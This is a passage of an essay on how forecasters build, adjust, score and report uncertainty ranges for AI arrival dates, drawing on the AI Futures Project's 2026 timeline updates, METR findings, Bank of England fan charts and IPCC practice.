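The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to METR's measurements, which showed a faster trend than before. The two forecasters cut their doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months on a simple exponential trend. This change of opinion may therefore account for a third to a half of Kokotajlo's shift.

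In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, their favourite, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((uplift at arrival − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

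Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at arrival, and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 5 × log₂(19) = 21 months, which puts arrival in May 2028. The next table changes one number at a time, using other values that the update mentions.

| Change | Arrival |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | autumn 2027 |
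| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at arrival is 32 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift can in principle be measured, yet varying it across the values in the table moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years.

Each author assigned weights to the three methods, with uplift weighted most heavily, and the model combined the results. The methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but the same people had chosen the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project says they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs. The methods also share most of their structure. Each estimates how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs, and the same model converts that amount into a date. If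 the model is wrong about how fast effective compute will grow, all three dates will be wrong.

Such agreement gives little support. Averaging three estimates with equal spreads cuts the spread by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The group's model avoided this problem because it drew from the three methods in proportion to their weights instead of averaging them. Kokotajlo's final forecast was still slightly more confident than the model's because of the agreement.

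### Adjusting the output by hand

The authors adjust the model's output to get what they call their all-things-considered forecasts. In August, Halstead thought the model's probability that the Automated Coder would arrive soon was too high, and lowered the chance of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Halstead also lowered the chance of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which roughly doubles the probability of a later arrival. In each run, Halstead capped the length of the period after the Automated Coder, drawing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to represent faster production of computer hardware. In a quarter of the runs, Halstead also set a minimum of six months for this period, in case of delays that the model leaves out.

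Lifland has usually moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. The April 2025 model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland changed it to 2030 and in August 2026 still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Unknown mistakes are a good reason to widen a range, but they justify a later median only if past mistakes have mostly made forecasts too early. Even then, the adjustment may not help. Kaack and colleagues found that correcting energy projections for past bias usually made them worse.

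Hand adjustments make a forecast harder to check, because nobody can reproduce them by running the code. The group handles this well by publishing the model's output and the adjusted forecast side by side, so readers can later score both.

### The surprise of November 2026

The next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came less than three months later, largely because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

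This was a fair test because the group had named the quantity long before they knew its value. Soon after the December 2025 model came out, one of its authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that they were eager to compare the model with real-world data on this speed-up. The three methods that agreed in August did not predict this result, and the group's estimate of the early research speed-up, which they lowered in December 2025, now looks too low.

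The 1.7 is partly a judgement. It is close to 2^0.8, which assigns AI 80% of the acceleration on a log scale. The same conversion turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the central figure would be 1.4. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in the computing power used for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, which would reduce AI's share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had seen only the redacted report.

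The update now gives a unanimous forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. If the forecast is right, Lifland's hand adjustment from 2028 to 2030 went in the wrong direction.

Lifland and colleagues used a filtering method that is worth copying with care. They kept the existing model but discarded every run without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering is an easy way to update a simulation, but it keeps the equations that made the observed result seem so unlikely. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 runs in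 10,000 would remain, and they would be the ones with the most extreme inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so the February date is less reliable than it appears.

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's finding concerns only the speed of AI research. People who expect a long delay between automating AI research and automating everything else usually attribute it to a shortage of data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that shortage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

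### Scoring a range of dates

Coverage is the simplest test of a forecaster's ranges, but it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Suppose a reviewer rejects any forecaster whose 90% ranges contain 15 or fewer of 20 outcomes. The reviewer would reject only 4% of forecasters whose true coverage is 90%, but would accept 63% of those whose true coverage is 80%.

The 20 outcomes also need to be separate events. The group's successive forecasts of the Automated Coder all concern one event, so they count as little more than one observation. Different forecasters can also make the same error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost all had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and forecasters with excellent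 records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

A forecaster can also achieve perfect coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

score = width of the range + (2 / a) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Here a is the probability left outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. A lower score is better. Each year outside an 80% range therefore adds 10 points to the score, and each year outside a 90% range adds 20. The table shows scores for the August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder, which give the 10th and 90th percentiles, under two possible arrival dates.

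| Forecaster | 80% range | Score if it arrives in January 2028 | Score if it arrives in January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 to April 2030 | 3.25 | 50.75 |
| Halstead | January 2027 to January 2050 | 23 | 23 |
| Lifland | June 2027 to October 2070 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

Kokotajlo's narrow range scores better than Lifland's unless the Automated Coder arrives after about April 2034, but the size of the gap depends on the scale. If it arrives in January 2028, Lifland's score in years is 13 times Kokotajlo's (lower is better), mostly because Lifland's range ends so late, with only 10% of the probability beyond that end. On the logarithm of the waiting time, Lifland's range is less than twice as wide as Kokotajlo's, at 4.0 against 2.2. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the scale before the outcome is known. They should also decide how to recognise the event, because an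 Automated Coder is defined by what a company would prefer to do, and companies might never face that choice.

### Testing a forecast before the date arrives

Even when the final date is far off, the model can produce predictions for earlier years. In the running example, the quantity should grow by 2 × g × m doublings in the first two years, with a median of 1.6 and a 90% range of 0.95 to 2.7. Growth of only half a doubling would cast serious doubt on the forecast many years before the end of the range of arrival dates.

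Others can derive such tests when the forecaster provides none. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction more precise and works out what progress would have to look like before early 2027 for the prediction to be likely to come true. It credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all, but says intermediate ones would have been welcome.

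Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded the intermediate predictions in their AI 2027 scenario. They calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, with 100% meaning that reality was moving exactly as fast as the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had expected it to rise from 72% to 85%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. By August they estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

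These choices make a large difference. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The August grading also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the slowest measures, so part of the apparent improvement may come from dropping these predictions. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an author accepted that they perhaps should have left out public awareness of AI, their largest miss, because AI doesn't advance faster when more people know about it. Leaving it out would have given earlier dates.

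The forecasters used the grade to adjust their dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates assume that the pace stays constant, although the scenario's central claim is that AI will speed up its own development.

### What a grade can reveal about a multiplier

A grade for overall pace can't show which input was wrong. In the running example, the forecast speed g × m has a median of 0.8 doublings a year. Suppose the measured speed is 75% of that, or 0.6. The growth data would fit equally well whether the trend was as expected and policy slowed it more than expected, to 0.6, or the trend was only 0.75 and policy had the expected effect.

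A simulation will still appear to distinguish between them. If the forecaster keeps only the runs with a speed near 0.6, the typical multiplier is 0.63 and the typical trend is 0.95. The simulation attributes 82% of the shortfall to policy because the forecaster initially assigned 82% of the variance to the policy multiplier. A forecaster who started out more certain about policy would get a different split from the same data.

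The grading had a separate category for AI 2027's research multiplier, which avoids this problem in principle. In February the multiplier was behind pace, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, METR's report had put it five months ahead. This category is a weak test of the original multiplier, since its result can change this much within a year, partly because forecasters revise their view of the starting point.

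The grading contains almost nothing about policy multipliers. The scenario predicted one large policy change by mid-2026, in which the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. The AI Futures Project judged that this had probably not happened, so the effect that the scenario attached to the policy remains untested. To test a policy multiplier, a forecaster needs a law that takes effect and predictions made beforehand for both the developers the law covers and similar developers it doesn't cover.

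### Widening a range for undisclosed search

Forecasters may try many curves and inputs but publish only one version. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds automated trading systems, proposes widening published ranges to allow for this. If a trader tests 200 worthless strategies on past data, the best one will on average look 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, by luck. A correction used in finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio, reduces a strategy's measured performance according to how many the trader tried. Saks adapts this correction to AI forecasts, so that the range widens with the number of versions the forecaster tried.

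The diagnosis is sound. The superexponential curve and its rival both fitted METR's data, and a forecaster who tried several such curves and reported the range from one would be hiding real uncertainty. The correction is harder to defend, and Saks admits several of the difficulties:

- The financial formula assumes that returns are independent and behave the same way over time, which AI progress does not.
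- Forecasters rarely disclose how many versions they tried, and often nobody could count them.
- A trading strategy has a measured return, while a forecast of a distant event has no comparable performance figure, so someone has to invent one.

The formula also corrects for choosing the version that best fits the past, but a forecaster with a policy multiplier is more likely to keep adjusting it until the date looks plausible. This moves the centre of the forecast, and widening the range is a poor way to correct that.

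Before doing the calculation, Saks publicly predicted that the method would widen the range of Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known AI forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. In the running example, multiplying the standard deviation of ln T by 1.285 would give a range of 3.2 to 12.2 years, while multiplying it by 2.3 would give 1.9 to 20.7 years. Saks reports the failed prediction prominently and concludes that the method worked and only the prediction was wrong.

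That conclusion goes too far. The prediction tested Saks's intuition about a formula, and neither result could have shown whether the widened ranges contain the truth as often as they should. The 1.285 figure is an unvalidated input until someone applies the correction to old forecasts with known outcomes and measures coverage before and after.

Saks also recommends hindcasting the forecasts themselves, which does not require an estimate of how many versions the forecaster tried. A public record of versions also helps. In the AI Futures Project's updates, a change in modelling moved the project's dates by three to five years within nine months, and new evidence and revised judgements then moved two authors' medians about two years in the other direction. These shifts are a better guide to the uncertainty in the project's forecasts than a correction factor borrowed from finance.

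## Reporting the interval

Most readers of a forecast see one sentence and perhaps a chart. That sentence has to tell them what the range is, under what conditions it applies and how much of it comes from judgement. A forecaster can prepare the published result in seven steps:

1. Call the range a simulation interval and explain in plain words what it contains.
2. State the conditions, which are the trend, the policy scenario and the definition of arrival.
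3. Show the range from past data alone, then with the judged multiplier, then with a wider spread for the multiplier.
4. List the source of every input and the share of the variance due to judgement.
5. Give the probability that the technology never arrives, even if the model simply assumes that it is zero.
6. Round the numbers to what the inputs support.
7. Publish the code, the random seed and the date of the forecast.

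### Why the name matters

The measurement guide that OIML republishes allows inputs to be based on "professional judgement", but it does not accept the term "confidence interval" for the result. Even researchers misread that term. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about a confidence interval. Both groups endorsed more than three on average. A common mistake is to think that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

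For a simulation interval, that reading roughly matches what the forecaster believes, so the reader gets the probability right but is likely to misjudge its source. The term "confidence interval" suggests that the width comes from data and that another team with the same data would get much the same range. In the running example, a more confident view of policy was enough to narrow the range to 4.6 to 8.6 years.

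"Simulation interval" is an unfamiliar term, so it needs an explanation such as "nine in ten simulated dates fall in this range". OIML also asks for a note on whether the range leaves equal probability on either side or is the shortest possible.

### Conditions that outsiders can check

The range of 3.7 to 10.5 years applies only if growth continues at the rate estimated from the past ten years, the licensing law starts today and stays in force, and "arrival" means 32 times today's level. An outsider should be able to check whether each condition has held. The forecaster can make "current policy continues" checkable by naming the laws in force on a given date. The forecast should also give calendar dates instead of "years from now", because people will still be quoting it long after it is published.

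Stating a forecast's conditions also helps to explain a miss. UK inflation in late 2022 was far above the Bank of England's August 2021 forecast. Bank staff later reran the 2021 models with actual energy prices and other actual conditions. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, attributes much of the error to changes in energy prices and other global factors. A technology forecaster could likewise rerun an old simulation with the policies that governments later adopted.

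Forecasters can use wrong conditions to excuse a bad forecast, though. A household that relied on the 2021 forecast still faced much higher prices than it expected, even if the models would have done well with the right energy prices. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that staff highlight large errors and their sources, especially errors that wrong conditions don't explain. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) responds to that recommendation. Technology forecasters should likewise report both the total error and the error that remains after they correct the conditions.

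### Three ranges side by side

The table shows the layers for the running example. The multiplier's share of the variance comes from the sensitivity analysis.

| What the range includes | Median | Middle 90% | Chance of arrival after year 10 | Variance due to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 5 years | 4.0 to 6.25 years | under 0.1% | none |
| Trend and judged multiplier | 6.25 years | 3.7 to 10.5 years | 7% | 82% |
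| The same, with the multiplier's spread doubled | 6.25 years | 2.4 to 16.4 years | 21% | 95% |

Readers who distrust the experts can use the range for the trend alone. Those who accept the experts' median but think they may be overconfident can use the widest range. Correcting for typical overconfidence would widen the spread 2.4 times, so doubling it is not an extreme test. The three ranges belong together in the main text, because few people will look for the widest one in an appendix.

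All three assume that the technology eventually arrives, and the forecaster should say so.

### Rounding

OIML's rule is to round the standard deviation to one or two significant digits, then round the estimate and the ends of the range to the same decimal place. The standard deviation of the simulated dates is about 2.1 years. Rounding it to two digits gives a range of 3.7 to 10.5 years, and rounding it to one gives 4 to 11 years.

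The interval is better reported in whole years, because a slight change in the experts' range would move its upper end by more than half a year. Rounding makes very little difference, since the range from 4 to 11 years still contains 88% of the simulated dates. The unrounded figures can go in a data file for use in other calculations.

### Rewriting an overconfident statement

Suppose the forecaster in the running example publishes this:

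> The technology will arrive in 6.25 years (95% CI 3.36–11.62, 10,000 simulations).

The arithmetic is correct, but almost every part of the sentence invites a wrong conclusion.

| Wording | What a reader may conclude | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| "will arrive" | Arrival is certain, whatever governments do | Every run assumes arrival and has the law in force from today |
| "6.25 years" | The estimate is good to within days | Lowering the median multiplier from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 0.9 years |
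| "95%" | Only one outcome in 20 would fall outside | The experts gave a 90% range, and an assumed bell curve supplies the probabilities beyond it |
| "CI" | The width comes from data | Judgement accounts for 82% of the variance |
| "3.36–11.62" | Both decimals mean something | A new random seed would typically move the upper end by about five weeks |
| "10,000 simulations" | There is a great deal of evidence | There is one trend and one judgement, and the runs only repeat the arithmetic |

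A better version is longer:

> If growth continues at its average rate of the past ten years, and the licensing law takes effect now and stays in force, the technology will probably reach 32 times today's level in 4 to 11 years. This range contains 90% of the simulated dates, and the median is about 6 years. Past data alone would give 4 to 6 years. The extra width comes from an expert panel's judgement that growth under the law will run at 0.5 to 1.3 times its past speed. Nobody has tested that judgement against a similar law. Doubling the panel's uncertainty widens the range to 2 to 16 years. The calculation assumes that the technology eventually reaches this level. The inputs, their sources and the code are public.

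The conditions come before the numbers, so someone who quotes only the first sentence will probably include the conditions. If there is room for only one line, it could be "4 to 11 years if the law stays in force, based largely on expert judgement".

### Doubt about the model itself

A panel of the US National Research Council considered whether a confidence interval should include the chance that the model is wrong. An appendix to its report, National Academies Press' *Models, Uncertainty, and Confidence Intervals*, divides the error in a model's estimates into four sources:

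- sampling variation in the main data
- sampling variation in other inputs, such as regression coefficients
- errors in the data and inputs
- a wrong model

Standard methods give an interval for the two kinds of sampling variation. An interval that also accounted for the chance that the model is wrong would require a list of the possible models and a probability that each is right. According to the appendix, many analysts believe that no such interval can have even approximate coverage. Some panel members would make an exception when there are a few equally likely versions of part of a model. The panel did not settle the question, but said that analysts need to communicate the spread between versions either way.

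The error in the running example's fitted speed comes from sampling variation. The policy multiplier is closer to a choice of model, so the panel's reasoning supports showing the trend alone as a separate layer.

In an illustration in the appendix, three versions of one model and two versions of a completely different model each produce a 95% confidence interval, and none of the five contains the true value. Only a range wide enough to span them all contains it, and nobody can say what probability that range has.

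The appendix warns that readers tend to mistake an interval based on sampling error for the total error, as they do with opinion polls. *Disentangling bias and variance in election polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) later compared 4,221 polls with election results and found that the typical error was about twice what most published margins implied.

A forecaster with a record of past forecasts can avoid much of this problem by setting the width from the typical past error, which reflects every source of error at once. But according to the appendix, the result depends on whether the record contains one past test, 10 or 20. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then with 20 tests the true typical error is between 0.8 and 1.4 times the measured one, with 90% confidence. The range is 0.7 to 1.6 times with 10 tests and 0.5 to 16 times with one. Any range derived from past forecasts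 should therefore be reported with the number of forecasts used.

### Separating probability from evidence

Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, reports express probability and confidence separately. Likelihood terms give the probability, so "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence, rated from very low to very high, reflects the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence, and can differ between the two ends of a range. In 2021 the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of long-run warming, with high confidence in the lower figure and medium confidence in the upper one.

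In the running example, the forecaster could report medium confidence in the trend and low confidence in the multiplier. But readers may not know what to do with a 90% range that comes with low confidence. Another IPCC practice is easier for them to use. In its 2013 report, the IPCC took the range that held the middle 90% of climate models' warming projections and called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, to allow for errors the models might share.

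If the range of 3.7 to 10.5 years has only a 66% chance of containing the arrival date, the 90% range is about 2.5 to 15 years, close to what doubling the multiplier's spread would give. The forecaster has to judge how much to widen the range, but doing so means putting a number on their doubts about the model.

### Labelling scenarios and judgements

Another option is to publish a range without a probability. Wang, whose paper estimates how much AI tools could speed up chip projects, uses three sets of hypothetical gains. A project that goes as far as a tested chip takes 14% less time in the conservative case, 32% less in the central case and 50% less in the most optimistic one. In the chart caption, Wang describes these as three constructed scenarios, "*not* an estimated confidence interval". Wang also lists the measurements that would turn the scenarios into a forecast, including how long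 each stage takes today and how often chips need a costly second manufacturing run.

Wang could easily have produced a more scientific-looking range by treating each stage's conservative and optimistic gains as a 90% range and simulating the stages independently. By a rough calculation, the whole project would then go 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, compared with 1.16 to 2.0 times in the published scenarios. This narrower range would come with a probability, but it would be based on the same evidence.

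The UK government's guidance for its analysts gives separate advice on simulation and judgement, and both apply to a judged multiplier in a Monte Carlo forecast. Its chapter *Conducting uncertainty analysis* presents Monte Carlo as a method for uncertainties that analysts understand well, and warns of "spurious accuracy" when the input distributions are wrong. When there is too little information or time for a full analysis, it says a judged range may be better than nothing. It still favours numbers over descriptive words, which people interpret very differently, and tells analysts to make clear that the range is a subjective opinion and not the result of analysis.

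The chapter also suggests that when one uncertainty has a much greater effect than the others, the forecaster can use it as a stand-in for the total. In the running example, the multiplier alone gives a range of 3.9 to 10 years, and the full simulation gives 3.7 to 10.5. The forecaster could skip the simulation and tell readers that the range is essentially the panel's opinion about the law, which they would be less likely to mistake for a statistical result.

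### The Bank of England's fan charts

Since 1996, when it began publishing fan charts for inflation, the Bank of England has tried to show the public both measured and judged uncertainty. The charts shade more probable paths darker. Their width drew on past forecast errors, but the rate-setting committee could adjust the fan, for instance by tilting it upwards when it thought high inflation was the greater risk.

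Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the economic growth fans less so. They also say that the charts "blurred" past errors and judgement, and Taylor makes the same criticism. A reader could not tell whether a wide fan meant that the Bank had often been wrong or that the committee was worried.

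MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that Bernanke wrote that the Bank of England's fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations", that the public pays them little attention and that the Bank should eliminate them. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios regularly. The Bank said it accepted all the recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*.

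The Bank of England now publishes scenarios but has not abolished its fan charts. In October 2025, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explained in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep the charts "for now", base them on past errors and describe the committee's view of the risks in words. In April 2026, when a conflict in the Middle East was driving up energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast.

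The July issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) includes fan charts again. The Bank sets the width of the fans from forecast errors since 2004 and expects the outcome to fall inside the fan "on 90 out of 100 occasions". It leaves out errors made during the pandemic, so the 90% figure applies only if nothing comparable happens, as the Bank says in the note under the chart. The report also gives a milder and an adverse scenario beside the central projection, and it says in words that strong inflationary pressure is a greater risk than weak pressure.

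In the July report, inflation peaked at about 3.2% in the central projection and at 4.5% in the adverse scenario. The November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projects 4.9% for the second quarter of 2027, above both peaks, after a further large rise in energy prices. The July report had said that outcomes above the adverse scenario were possible, but a reader who took the two scenarios as the ends of a range would have been misled within four months. Taylor passes on another warning, from former committee member Charles Goodhart, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the most likely.

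Taylor defends the fan chart by arguing that the uncertainty remains when the Bank stops drawing it, and that a forecast without a visible range looks more precise than it is. The current arrangement keeps the range but removes the committee's tilt, which is an improvement because people can now check the range's width against the record.

Technology forecasters can copy the separation, but few can copy the way the Bank sets the width. The Bank works from two decades of errors, which already include many policy surprises. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting of advanced AI lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. If the forecaster in the running example charted only the measured part, 4.0 to 6.25 years, and added a sentence saying that the law would probably slow progress, the chart would show a 90% range that the forecaster thinks has a 42% chance of containing the outcome. When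 the judged input is the largest source of uncertainty, it needs its own range on the chart.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

The economist Charles Manski has argued for years that reporting a single number is worse than reporting a wide range, though some analysts worry that readers will ignore the caveats or that a range of 2 to 16 years is too wide to be useful. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), Manski criticises official forecasts that give a single number where the evidence supports only a range. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2010 health care reform would cut the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The Office gave no range, although the estimate depended on how millions of people and companies would react to a new law. Manski also retells a story, possibly invented, in which an economist offers President Lyndon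 Johnson a range and Johnson demands a single number instead.

Experiments suggest that ordinary readers are more tolerant than that. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a figure such as the unemployment rate reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that it was uncertain reduced trust more.

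Numbers also help people understand the wording. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's likelihood terms in 24 countries and found that people read them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the gap. A forecaster who writes "will probably arrive in 4 to 11 years" should therefore add that this range contains nine in ten simulated dates.

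Reporting uncertainty can also improve decisions. In experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), people used forecasts of night-time temperatures to decide whether to salt roads. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and kept more trust in the forecast when it turned out to be wrong. But the format matters. When Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed a temperature range as a diagram, some people mistook its ends for the day's high and the night's low. Readers of a chart of arrival dates could similarly mistake the early end for the start of a gradual arrival and the late end for its completion. Forecasters can prevent this by explaining in the caption that the technology arrives on a single date somewhere in the range.

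This evidence favours publishing a range, but it doesn't show that readers will notice which part of its width comes from judgement. The experiments used weather forecasts, official statistics and climate statements, whose uncertainty was estimated largely from data. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, so readers may trust a judged range as much as a measured one. The separate range for the trend alone is the best available protection, because readers can see the difference between the two ranges without understanding the method.

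The objection that a wide range is useless has some force when the forecaster can't defend the spread of the multiplier at all. In that case, it is better to publish one date for each of several multipliers, labelled as scenarios, as Wang does. If the forecaster can defend the spread and the range is still wide, narrowing it to make it look useful would only hide the uncertainty.

### A reader's checklist

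These eight questions work for any published range of arrival dates:

1. **What counts as arrival?** Two people who disagree about the technology should be able to agree on whether it has arrived.
2. **Which policies does the range assume?** If it averages over several, the forecaster should give the probability of each.
3. **What range do past data give on their own?** In the Iranian forecast of childhood obesity, the trend alone gave a figure outside the published "confidence interval".
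4. **Who chose the policy multiplier, and on what evidence?** Check whether they gain from an early or a late date, and whether they chose it before seeing the result.
5. **What happens if the multiplier's spread doubles?** If the forecaster doesn't say, assume that the range is too narrow.
6. **In how many runs does the technology never arrive?** If the answer is none, find out whether the model allowed for it or the forecaster deleted those runs.
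7. **How often have earlier ranges from the same method contained the outcome?** "Three out of four" is weak evidence, and "nobody has checked" is a common answer.
8. **Can someone else change an input and run it again?** Code without the input values, or a range without a publication date, doesn't allow a proper check.
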